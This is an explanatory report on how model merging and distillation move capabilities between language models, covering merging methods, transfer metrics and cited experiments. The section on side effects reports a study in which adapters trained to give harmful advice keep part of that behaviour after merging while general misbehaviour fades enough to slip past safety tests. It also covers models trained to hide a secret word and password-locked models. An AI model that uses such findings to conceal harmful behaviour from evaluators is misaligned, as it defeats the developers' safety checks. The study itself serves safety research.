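# Model merging and distillation: how capability moves between AI models, and what that shows about where it comes from

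## What it means to transfer a capability

Model merging and distillation are two ways to give an AI model abilities that other models already have. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, usually without further training. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use distillation to turn large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and anyone with a computer and a few freely available models can try merging. Both methods cost far less than training a model from scratch. They also offer evidence about where a model's abilities come from.

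### How a language model gets its abilities

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network acts on the units after it, and training consists of adjusting them. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists open models that researchers commonly merge, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights.

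The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should fall on "Paris", a little on "a" or "known", and almost none on "seventeen". A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the program always picks the most likely token, the same question gets the same answer every time. If it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the answers vary, so the model has a success rate on each question.

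Developers first pre-train the network on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) reports that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

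Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as solved maths problems. It can change every weight, or it can leave them all frozen and train a LoRA adapter, a small update stored as pairs of thin tables of numbers and added to the frozen weights.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked examples. The model tries a task and the algorithm rewards success. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) describe a common version for maths in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*. The model writes, say, eight answers to a question, a checker marks them, and the update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. If all eight are wrong, the question does not affect the update.

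### Two routes from one model to another

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. In the simplest case, a program averages the weights in matching positions, so 0.30 in one model and 0.50 in another become 0.40 in the merged model. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* that this doesn't require the original training data. The merged model also takes no more compute to run than either original model. More complex methods scale, trim or subtract weights before adding them.

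All of these recipes need each number in one model to have a counterpart in the other, so the models must usually share an architecture, meaning the same arrangement and sizes of layers. A shared architecture is rarely enough. Song and Zheng regard a shared pre-trained starting point as the most important condition, because models that began as the same base model still use a given unit for much the same purpose. In models trained separately, the order of the units is arbitrary, so a plain average combines numbers that serve unrelated purposes.

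Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, so the two can have different architectures. In the simplest form, the student trains on text the teacher has written. With fuller access, it can train on soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token the teacher chose. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, describes outsiders who have only a teacher's outputs and train a student on those. Merging requires access to the models' weights, while distillation can be done through the same paid connection that ordinary customers use.

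The two methods can also be combined. Yang and colleagues describe FuseChat, which used distillation to give chat models of different shapes the shape of one of them, and then merged the results.

### What counts as a capability

Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as the tasks or functions a person or system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. Deciding whether a capability has moved between models requires a stricter definition, so here a capability means reliable performance on tasks outside the training examples.

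An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why a test of transfer must exclude the training examples. They sampled a small maths model's answers to a set of training questions and fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. Its accuracy rose from 64.0% to 74.7% on those questions, but only from 62.6% to 63.4% on test questions it had not trained on.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, ran a stricter test, using artificial problems whose novelty they could control. Each problem was a seven-step calculation with made-up operations on digits. The student models could already solve problems with a single chain of steps, but almost never problems with separate branches whose results had to be combined at the end. The students then learned by distillation, on a few branching patterns, from a teacher that could solve both kinds. On patterns absent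 from both the teacher's training and the distillation, they got 79.10% right, averaged over four base models. Control students, distilled from unchanged copies of themselves, got 0.72%, a difference that memory of particular problems cannot explain.

Defining a capability also requires a minimum success rate, because a model that samples its answers will sometimes get the right one by luck. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the model's chance of success stays above a fixed positive threshold, high enough for it to solve the task within a limited number of tries. If a model fails all of 128 tries, its true success rate is very probably below 3 in 128, or about 2.3%.

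Kim and colleagues use "capability" more loosely, to mean whether a model gets a question right at least once in many tries, typically 256. They call the average chance of success on a single try "accuracy". The two measures can rank models differently. In their toy example, one model solves three questions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.003, while a second solves each with probability 0.5. The first model has the higher accuracy, 0.60 against 0.50. Given 256 tries per question, though, the second is almost certain to solve all three, while the first still misses the hard question nearly half the time. This report calls the many-tries measure pass@k, where k is the number of tries, and keeps "capability" for the stricter sense.

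Three other things can be mistaken for a transferred capability. One is imitation of style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT that users had posted. Crowd workers who compared the answers blind rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The imitations had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the same training did not improve scores on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, and sometimes lowered them. Raters who lacked expertise or time took fluent, well-organised answers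 to be correct.

Training towards the benchmark can also inflate a score. The crudest form is data contamination, where test questions get into the training data and the score then measures recall. Distillation can cause this indirectly, because a teacher that saw the test questions may reproduce them in the text it writes for the student. If only the teacher is contaminated, its score rises and the student seems further behind than it is. Gudibande and colleagues warn that this may have affected their comparison, since ChatGPT may have trained on some of their test tasks. Training on material that merely resembles the test is a less clear-cut case. The same team took ten question-and-answer pairs from the validation set of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones. Students trained on these improved on Natural Questions, which is a real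 gain on one kind of question but weak evidence about their other abilities.

Transfer is hardest to distinguish from elicitation, which brings out an ability that the model already had. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so, where "reasonable" means that the prompt does not supply the ability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but could not include a French–English dictionary. This definition leaves out abilities that easy fine-tuning would bring out, which is a problem here because distillation usually is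 fine-tuning.

Researchers therefore sample the student many times before distillation. Suppose it solves a problem in 3 of 256 tries before distillation and in 200 of 256 afterwards. It has gained a capability by the definition above, since its performance is now reliable, but much of what it needed was probably already in its weights. If it had never solved the problem in the first 256 tries, the evidence that distillation added something new would be stronger but still not conclusive, because a prompt that nobody has found might have brought the ability out. Greenblatt and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult to show that a model lacks a capability.

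Researchers still disagree about whether distillation mostly gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Tang and Yang cite the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In that report, on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, raised pass@64, the share of maths problems solved at least once in 64 tries. But Tang and Yang also cite studies in which the undistilled models match or beat their distilled versions once both get enough tries.

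### Measuring how much moved

For distillation, the yardstick is the share of the gap closed:

share of the gap closed = (student after − student before) ÷ (teacher − student before)

If a student scores 40 on a test before distillation and 70 after, and its teacher scores 80, the student has gained 30 of the 40 points that separated them, or closed 75% of the gap. Kim and colleagues used RL to improve a small model, then distilled the improved version back into the original. The student's score rose from 62.6 to 74.2, which closed 95% of the gap to its teacher's 74.8.

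The share can be negative. Gudibande and colleagues' scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT reached 31, give the following results:

| LLaMA student | Imitation data | Before | After | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Broad conversations | 17 | 10 | −50% |
| 7 billion weights | Questions like the test | 17 | 22 | 36% |
| 13 billion weights | Broad conversations | 20 | 15 | −45% |
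| 13 billion weights | Questions like the test | 20 | 27 | 64% |

The student can also close more than 100% of the gap between its score and the teacher's, because it can end up outscoring the teacher. It keeps much of what it learned in pre-training, and may make better use of the teacher's answers than the teacher does. This is common in weak-to-strong transfer, where the student is larger or more capable than its teacher. If a weak teacher that scores 60 raises a strong student's score from 50 to 70, the student has closed 200% of the gap.

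Researchers in that area prefer a related measure, "performance gap recovered", which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it as the distilled student's lead over the weak teacher, divided by the lead the same strong model would have had after training on correct answers. If correct answers would have taken the student in the example to 80, it has recovered 50%. A score of zero means that the student does no better than its teacher. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure breaks down when the weak teacher outscores the strong model trained on correct answers. The share of the gap closed has a similar weakness. When teacher and student start almost level, a point or two of noise can produce an enormous percentage, and when the student starts ahead, the figure is meaningless.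 The share of the gap closed should therefore always be reported with the raw scores.

For merging, the yardstick is retention, the part of a model's original score on a skill that remains after the merge. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, add a correction that matters more than it seems to. They count both scores from a floor, the score that the base model already gets without any fine-tuning:

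retention = (merged − floor) ÷ (original − floor)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 50%, the score from guessing, to 90%, and a merge then lowers it to 80%. The merged model has kept 30 of the 40 points that fine-tuning added, so its retention is 75%. Dividing 80 by 90 would give 89%, because that counts the points the base model gets by guessing. In one of Zhou and Rodolà's tests, leaving out this baseline inflated retention by roughly nine points.

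Neither measure covers skills that nobody tested. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) uses the term "retention assumption" for the inference that a student that matches the teacher on the main score has kept the teacher's relevant capabilities. The inference is invalid because two models can get the same number of questions right while differing in which inputs they fail on or are confident about. Wang cites a study of distilled code models in which accuracy scores did not reveal behavioural discrepancies of up to 62%.

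A student's results can differ even across ordinary benchmarks, so any claim that it has closed some share of the gap applies only to a particular test. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) distilled three teachers into the same small model with an identical recipe. The student with the best summarization score, 75.1, scored below 58 on classification, while a student of another teacher scored 71.0 on summarization and had the best classification score, 66.3. The students in *Imprinting* (2026) improved on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style benchmark close to what they had trained on, but most of their scores on graduate-level science questions and on following explicit instructions stayed near those of untrained models.

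### Where capability might come from

Merging and distillation each change some of the possible sources of a model's abilities and hold others fixed. A merge uses no new data and keeps the architecture, while distillation gives the student new training data and usually keeps its architecture. One possible source is the training data, including any text from a teacher. Another is the network's architecture and number of weights, which would determine what it can learn. The third is the training process. On this view, the same network trained on the same data gains different abilities depending on how its weights are adjusted, whether by predicting text, copying a teacher, or trial and reward.

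## How fine-tuned models are merged, and what they gain

Most merges combine several fine-tuned versions of one base model. All the versions started with the same weights, so a program can calculate how much fine-tuning raised or lowered each weight. Merging methods differ mainly in how they combine these changes.

### Averaging and task arithmetic

The simplest method is the plain average:

merged = (version 1 + version 2 + … + version n) ÷ n

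Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, worked with the movements themselves. Subtracting the base model from a fine-tuned version gives a task vector, a list with one entry for every weight. Task arithmetic adds these lists to the base model:

task vector = fine-tuned version − base

merged = base + λ × (α₁ × task vector 1 + α₂ × task vector 2 + …)

Each α sets how much one version counts, and λ scales the whole update. A negative α subtracts that version's task vector to weaken something the version learned.

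If every α is 1 and λ is 1/n, task arithmetic gives the plain average. The choice of λ can strongly affect the result. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 base model, one each on maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use. The maths specialist scored 67.4% on AIME 2025, a hard maths competition. The plain average of the five models scored 35.6%, because each specialist's update counted for only a fifth. Task arithmetic with a tuned λ scored 67.1%, and the merge took 0.62 minutes. Cai and colleagues chose their settings using quick runs on some of the test benchmarks, including AIME 2025, which probably inflates the 67.1% a little.

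Suppose a model had only three weights, and two fine-tuned versions of it had these task vectors:

version A: (2, 0.1, −1)
version B: (2, −0.1, 1.5)

Their average is (2, 0, 0.25). The first weight rose by 2 in both versions, and the average keeps that full increase. Their tiny opposite changes to the second weight cancel, probably without harm. Their changes to the third weight were large and opposite, so the average keeps almost nothing of either.

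### Methods for updates that conflict

TIES, which Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, deals with the second and third weights separately. It first trims each task vector, keeping only the largest changes (the top 10%, for example) and resetting the rest to zero. In the example, this removes 0.1 and −0.1. It then chooses a sign for each weight by adding up the remaining changes. For the third weight, −1 + 1.5 is positive, so it chooses plus. Finally, it discards the changes with the opposite sign and averages the others. Only version B's change remains for the third weight, so the result is (2, 0, 1.5).

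TIES keeps only the changes in the winning direction, so any skill of version A that depended on lowering the third weight may suffer. Implementations differ in the last step. The formula in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) divides by the total number of versions, including those that lost the vote, which would make the third entry 0.75.

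DARE (drop and rescale) sets a random fraction p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.5, version A's vector might become (4, 0, −2) on one draw and (0, 0.2, 0) on another. Each entry keeps its original value on average, but fewer changes from different versions affect the same weight. Developers often then run TIES on the thinned vectors. A later variant, DELLA, bases each change's chance of being dropped on its size.

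Model Stock takes a more cautious approach. It treats the fine-tuned versions as points scattered around an unknown ideal centre, and estimates that centre by moving from their average part of the way back to the base model:

merged = t × average + (1 − t) × base

t = n cos θ ÷ (1 + (n − 1) cos θ)

Here θ is the typical angle between the versions' task vectors, which the method measures layer by layer. If the vectors all point the same way, cos θ and t are both 1, and the result is the plain average. If they are at right angles, t is 0 and the result is the base model. In the example, cos θ is about 0.44, so t is about 0.62.

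| Method | Update added to the base model |
|---|---|
| Plain average | (2, 0, 0.25) |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | (4, 0, 0.5) |
| TIES, averaging only the versions that agree | (2, 0, 1.5) |
| TIES, dividing by all versions | (2, 0, 0.75) |
| Model Stock | (1.23, 0, 0.15) |

Subspace methods find structure across many weights. The weights of a layer form tables of numbers, and a standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits a table into a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength. *Model Merging*, a doctoral thesis by Crisostomi (2026), explains that a few strong patterns make up most of a typical task vector. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest patterns from each version (the top third if there are three versions), adjusts them until patterns from different versions no longer overlap, and adds them up. Iso-C adds the task vectors first and then gives every pattern in the sum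 the same strength, so strengths of 10, 4 and 1 would all become 5. This stops one dominant task from outweighing the others, but it also makes the weakest pattern five times stronger, and the weakest patterns may be noise. Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weak patterns, up to a threshold, and can be added to task arithmetic or TIES.

### Why averaging can work at all

The average of two working networks won't necessarily work. Training lowers the loss, a number that is small when the model gives high probability to the right tokens. Imagine a model with one weight, w, and a loss of (w − 3)². Two models with weights 2 and 4 each have a loss of 1, and their average, 3, has a loss of 0. But if the loss had two valleys, one at 2 and one at 10, the average of two good models could be 6, which might be the top of the ridge between them. In that case, we would expect merging collapse, a severe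 drop in performance after a merge.

Two models have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all along the straight line between them. Song and Zheng measure this by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the worse model's loss. When the barrier is close to zero, any weighted average of the two models works about as well as they do.

In 2018, Garipov and colleagues found that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks, even where loss rises along the straight line between them. The same year, Izmailov and colleagues introduced stochastic weight averaging, which averages copies of a network saved during a single training run, and found that the average did better on new data. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues defined linear mode connectivity and showed that straight paths of low loss connect networks that share part of their training. Models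 fine-tuned from the same base share all of their pre-training. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues averaged models fine-tuned with different settings, calling the results "model soups", and found that they were more accurate. Task vectors then extended the approach to models fine-tuned for different tasks.

The distance between the models' weights is part of the explanation. Song and Zheng show that the averaged model's loss can exceed the mean of the two models' losses by at most (L ÷ 8) × distance², where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the distance makes this worst case four times smaller. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, while two models trained from different random starting points end up far apart, and their units must be lined up before a merge makes sense. Nobody knows L for a real language model, so the bound explains the trend but can't be used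 to predict whether a given merge will work.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, measured the barriers directly. They trained LoRA adapters for five domains on Qwen 3.5 models of three sizes, up to 4 billion weights. They saved each adapter at points from a quarter to five times the training time that gave the lowest loss on held-out examples. The barrier between adapters rose steadily with training but stayed below 0.35 even at the longest training time. The paper measures barriers from the average of the two endpoints, which is slightly stricter than Song and Zheng's measure. The adapters apparently stayed in the base model's valley. An adapter can change the weights only in a restricted way, so the same may not hold for models in which every weight was free to change.

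Overtraining still hurt some merging methods, even though the adapters stayed in one valley. Plain averaging did best with adapters trained for less than the ideal time, and by five times the ideal it had lost 14 to 23 percentage points of accuracy. TIES did best with overtrained adapters, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than it did at the ideal time. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that overtraining adds changes specific to each adapter, which TIES removes by trimming and voting but plain averaging keeps. However, an earlier study of smaller models of other kinds found that overtraining hurt TIES as well.

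Crisostomi's thesis gives another reason why adding task vectors can work. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. After one step, a task vector is therefore the gradient on that version's data multiplied by a small negative number. The gradient on maths plus the gradient on code is the gradient on both together, so adding the two one-step task vectors to the original model gives the same model as one step of joint training. With more steps the match becomes approximate, because the maths and code versions have moved apart and their gradients are computed at different weights.

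### What merging published models gains

Researchers who study merging often train the models themselves, each for a distinct job, but Hitit and colleagues merged models that were mostly made for other reasons. They took four base models (Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion) and twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each. These included models for Italian, finance, web search and formal proofs, and several with their safety refusals removed. For each base model, they merged 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 versions, using fifteen random combinations at each size, and then all twelve. They tried six merging methods and scored every merged model on sixteen standard benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions on common sense, science and medicine.

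Only 12 of the 48 single versions beat the base model they came from, and the average version scored 1.11 points below its base. The four base models averaged 55.3. The table gives the average change from that score, in percentage points, after merging different numbers of versions.

| Method | 2 versions | 4 versions | 8 versions | 12 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
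| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic + Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES + Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |

With four or more versions, task arithmetic, the oldest of the six methods, gained far more than any other method without an add-on. Model Stock also improved steadily, but its average gain never passed 0.13 points. From six versions upwards, every task arithmetic merge beat the base model. The software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of versions, and λ was set to 1, so task arithmetic was in effect a plain average of the versions. Without that division, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose.

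Merging more versions made TSV-Merge and Iso-C worse. Both moved the weights much further from the base model than task arithmetic did, often several times as far, and Hitit and colleagues think this took the merged models out of the base model's valley. But Iso-C, the worst method overall, also had the biggest gain on any single benchmark, 13.07% on a test of physical reasoning.

Hitit and colleagues also compared the merges with the best single version of each base, and reported that the twelve-model average won in three of the four families, which is probably too many. The reported margins were 0.82 points for the smaller Llama, 1.72 for the smaller Qwen and 1.49 for the larger Qwen, with a loss of 0.58 for the larger Llama, where one version was unusually strong. But the "best" version of the smaller Qwen scored 54.5, and by the paper's own count nine of the twelve versions scored higher,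 three of them above the base model's 55.3. The merge was only 0.88 points above the base, so it beat the true best version by less than that, if at all. The other families have the same problem to different degrees.

TIES and Model Stock stayed close to the base model largely because of the set-up. The versions' task vectors are nearly at right angles, with cosines mostly close to zero. With a cosine of 0.01 and twelve versions, Model Stock's formula gives t ≈ 0.11, so the merge keeps about a tenth of the average update. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1 because accuracy fell at every larger value they tried. They suspect that trimming and voting leave a few large changes that no longer cancel out. When the versions had unrelated purposes, the changes with the most votes need not encode any shared skill.

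That may reconcile this result with that of Kozodoi and colleagues, whose best merges used TIES or DARE followed by TIES. Each of their adapters had a separate job, and the tests measured those jobs. Hitit and colleagues saw something similar when they merged three maths models with three medical ones. On Qwen3 8B, every method gave a combined model that did about as well on each subject as a merge of that subject's models alone. Methods that resolve conflicts seem to need versions with clear specialities, and averaging is the safer choice for versions without them.

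### Averaging one model with its earlier selves

Averaging also helps during the pre-training of a single model. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the average of several recent checkpoints often has a lower loss than the newest one. *WSM* (2025) distinguishes this use of merging from combining independently trained models, which is meant to bring their abilities together. Averaging checkpoints from one run smooths out noise, an idea that goes back to work by Polyak and Juditsky in 1992.

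The noise arises because each training step uses a small random sample of the data, so the weights jitter around the path they would otherwise follow. Developers usually lower the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, towards the end of training to reduce the jitter. This is called decay or annealing. Averaging checkpoints afterwards can have much the same effect. If eight checkpoints differed only by independent noise, averaging them would cut the variance of that noise to an eighth, and near the bottom of a valley the extra loss it causes would shrink in proportion.

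Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* that averaging the checkpoints of a model trained at a constant learning rate produced a model that matched an annealed one at any point in training. *WSM* worked out how to weight the checkpoints so that their average approximates a chosen decay schedule.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Extra-Merge*, measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints of GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-weight model, saved every 500 steps. Halfway between two consecutive checkpoints, the loss was clearly lower than at either of them. Training had been stepping from one wall of a valley in the loss to the other, and the midpoint was nearer the floor. When they averaged the checkpoints in groups of eight, the loss fell all the way along the line from one average to the next.

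They also found that five successive averages lay almost on a straight line, which accounted for more than 94% of the variation between them, and took the line to be the valley floor. Their method follows the line past the last average until the loss stops falling, which lowered the loss further without more training. The 94% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints, and a pure random walk in many dimensions, smoothed the same way, would put about 96% of its variation on one line. The fall in loss beyond the last average is better evidence that the direction is real.

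The gain from averaging checkpoints depends on how much they differ. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes a pre-training run of 25 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, the developers built merges over three lengths of recent history and compared the best of the three with the checkpoint itself. The merge's advantage narrowed once the learning rate began to fall, because the later checkpoints had less jitter for averaging to remove. Some advantage remained, and the developers chose a merge as the final base model. The comparison slightly favours merging, because the best of three merges may have scored well by luck.

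### Transfer or noise reduction

The gain from checkpoint averaging is almost entirely noise reduction, because the checkpoints were all learning the same skills. It is harder to say what the average of twelve published models has gained.

Part of the gain looks like the same thing. Hitit and colleagues did not fit a curve to their task arithmetic results, but the averages lie close to a simple one:

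change from the base score ≈ 1.2 − 2.3 ÷ n

This gives −1.1 for one version, +0.6 for four and +1.0 for twelve, always within about 0.13 points of the measured average. One natural reading of the two terms is that each version's update does some good, in proportion to how far it moves the weights, and some damage, in proportion to the square of that distance. Averaging n updates that are at right angles keeps their average benefit but only 1/n of their average damage. On this reading, a typical version gained about 1.2 points of general ability from its fine-tuning and lost about 2.3, and merging mostly removed the loss.

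Noise reduction alone cannot explain the 1.2-point gain. If the versions were the base model plus random disturbance, averaging them would bring the score back towards the base model's but not above it. The updates had something useful in common, though it may have been only extra practice at answering questions. The benchmarks could not have detected much else, since a multiple-choice test of common sense doesn't show whether the merged model can still prove theorems or speak good Italian.

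The specialists that Cai and colleagues trained give much clearer evidence of transfer. Task arithmetic produced a model that scored 67.1% on AIME 2025, a math competition, and 48.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, although none of its five parents could do both.

| Model | Maths (AIME 2025) | Code (LiveCodeBench v5) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths specialist | 67.4 | 21.7 |
| Code specialist | 45.4 | 44.4 |
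| Instruction-following specialist | 17.1 | 14.2 |
| Plain average of all five | 35.6 | 27.8 |
| Task arithmetic on all five | 67.1 | 48.2 |

The instruction-following specialist serves as a rough control. It came from the same base model and had plenty of fine-tuning, yet it was poor at both maths and code. The merged model's scores in those subjects therefore depended on what the maths and code specialists had learned, rather than on fine-tuning in general. They also required a λ large enough to keep those skills. The same merge kept almost none of the fifth specialist's skill at using tools.

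## Which capabilities survive a merge

Merging can keep an ability, weaken it or, in principle, create one that no parent had. Cai and colleagues trained five specialist models, each for a skill that a benchmark then measured. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour in unintended ways, and merging affects those side effects differently from the trained skills.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Zhou and Rodolà define an emergent capability as a behaviour that arises from fine-tuning but that nobody trained for. They merged published LoRA adapters that each had a trained skill and an emergent one, and measured both.

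Some of the adapters came from research on emergent misalignment. Researchers had trained them on one narrow kind of harmful answer, either bad medical advice or risky financial advice, and the resulting models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, for example about boredom or a dinner party. The trained skill here is bad advice in one field, and the emergent capability is harmful behaviour in general. Zhou and Rodolà mixed each adapter with a second one:

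merged = base + (1 − λ) × adapter A + λ × adapter B

They rescaled adapter B to the size of adapter A, so that λ measures how much the merge has diluted A. The table gives the share of the general misbehaviour that remained, relative to the weighted average of the two parents if B was the other harmful adapter, or to adapter A alone if B was benign.

| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
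|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, harmful partner | 89% | 84% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, benign partner | 78% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful partner | 92% | 86% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, benign partner | 77% | 30% | 5% | 1% |

Merging two adapters with the same side effect kept 83–96% of that effect at every mixing weight tested. When a harmful adapter was merged with a benign one, halving the harmful adapter's weight removed about 99% of the misbehaviour, much more than a proportional loss of 50%.

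The trained skill also faded, but more slowly than the emergent misbehaviour. On Qwen2.5 14B at λ = 0.4, the medical adapter kept 37% of its bad medical advice and only 10% of its emergent misbehaviour. Across four harmful adapters and seven mixing weights, the emergent misbehaviour faded significantly faster than the trained skill in 22 of 28 settings and significantly slower in none. TIES, which trims small changes and takes a vote on signs, reduced both more than a linear merge did. On the same model at λ = 0.1, TIES kept 48% of the emergent misbehaviour and 66% of the trained skill, while a linear merge kept 85% of each.

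Zhou and Rodolà then removed the partner and deleted parts of a single adapter. When they kept a random 60% of its entries, about 30% of the trained behaviour survived on Qwen2.5 14B, but never more than about 10% of the emergent behaviour. They conclude that an adapter stores trained behaviour redundantly, so it can survive the loss of some entries, and that it stores emergent behaviour less redundantly. Keeping the largest quarter of the entries preserved most of both behaviours.

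A developer who merges a suspicious adapter into a benign mixture may therefore find no general misbehaviour in safety tests, even though the merged model still gives some bad medical advice. The size of the other adapter's update also matters. When Zhou and Rodolà skipped the rescaling and mixed in 10% of a strongly aligned adapter trained for retrieval, both kinds of harm disappeared.

### An ability that only joint training produced

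The same paper tests whether a merge can create an ability, using activation oracles. These are adapters that teach a model to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One parent was trained to classify activations, and the other to answer questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. A third adapter was trained on both tasks. Zhou and Rodolà asked all of them to find a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal. None of the oracles had been trained on this task.

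On Qwen3 8B, the jointly trained oracle found the secret word 23.7% of the time, and neither parent exceeded 9.5%. Merging the two parents by several methods and with many weights gave scores between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge kept 53% of the joint oracle's score on secret words, though it kept 84% of its trained skill at classification.

Zhou and Rodolà offer a geometric explanation. Suppose one parent's update points east and the other's points north. Weighted sums of the two can reach any point on the ground but none above it. If joint training moves the weights one step east, one north and two up, the part on the ground has squared length 1² + 1² = 2, out of a total of 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. The best weighted sum then captures 33% of the joint update's squared length.

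For the real adapters, the best weighted sum captured 37% on Qwen3 8B and 30% on Gemma 2 9B. Choosing separate weights for every module raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The two parents' updates were almost at right angles, with cosines of 0.08 and 0.04, so they were not cancelling each other out. Most of the change from joint training was in directions that neither parent's update had taken.

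Zhou and Rodolà also tested the missing part directly. The base model found no secret words when they added only this part. Adding it gradually to the best weighted sum raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%.

The 30–37% figure is weaker evidence than these tests. Two adapters trained on the same data from different random starts could end up far apart and still behave alike, so distance from one joint update doesn't prove that the ability is out of reach. Every merge scored low in the tests, including those made with TIES, which can produce updates that are not weighted sums of the parents.

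All of these experiments merged LoRA adapters on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, so merges of fully fine-tuned models might behave differently. The claim about creation rests on one secret-word task.

### When a merge collapses

Some merges damage even the skills the parent models were trained for. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of eight short language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model, using five methods.

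The damage from merging depended heavily on the task. With plain averaging on Qwen2.5 3B, the merged model lost 1.8% of its original score on judging the sentiment of a sentence, but 25.7% on deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. On the 7B model, all five merging methods produced a score of exactly 63.2% on the question-pair task. About 63% of the pairs in that benchmark are not duplicates, so the merged models were probably answering "not duplicates" every time. On a third task, working out what a pronoun refers to, plain averaging reduced the score from 78.9% to 19.7%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

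Cao and colleagues conclude that whether a merged model collapses depends on the tasks being combined and hardly at all on the merging method. Their statistical test found a very strong effect of task and no significant effect of method. Their conclusion overstates the case, because DARE, which randomly drops some of the weight changes from fine-tuning and enlarges the rest, did much worse than the other methods on several models. On Llama 3.1 8B, its average performance loss was 66%, against 22% for plain averaging.

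They also looked for a warning sign that a developer could check before merging. They ran the specialists on the same few inputs from each task and measured the distance between their hidden states, the activations that one layer passes to the next. Across all 28 pairs of Qwen2.5 3B specialists, this distance correlated significantly with the loss after merging for every method except DARE. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including the share of weights that had moved in opposite directions and the cosine between task vectors, did not correlate significantly with the loss for any method.

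Hidden states might matter for a simple reason. If two models' hidden states for an input are 10 units apart, no merged state can be less than 5 units from both. Cao and colleagues prove a general form of this, but their bound applies to hidden states and not directly to accuracy. Their theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the models has a low loss, which would rule out a collapse, so the correlation is better evidence than the theorem that hidden states matter.

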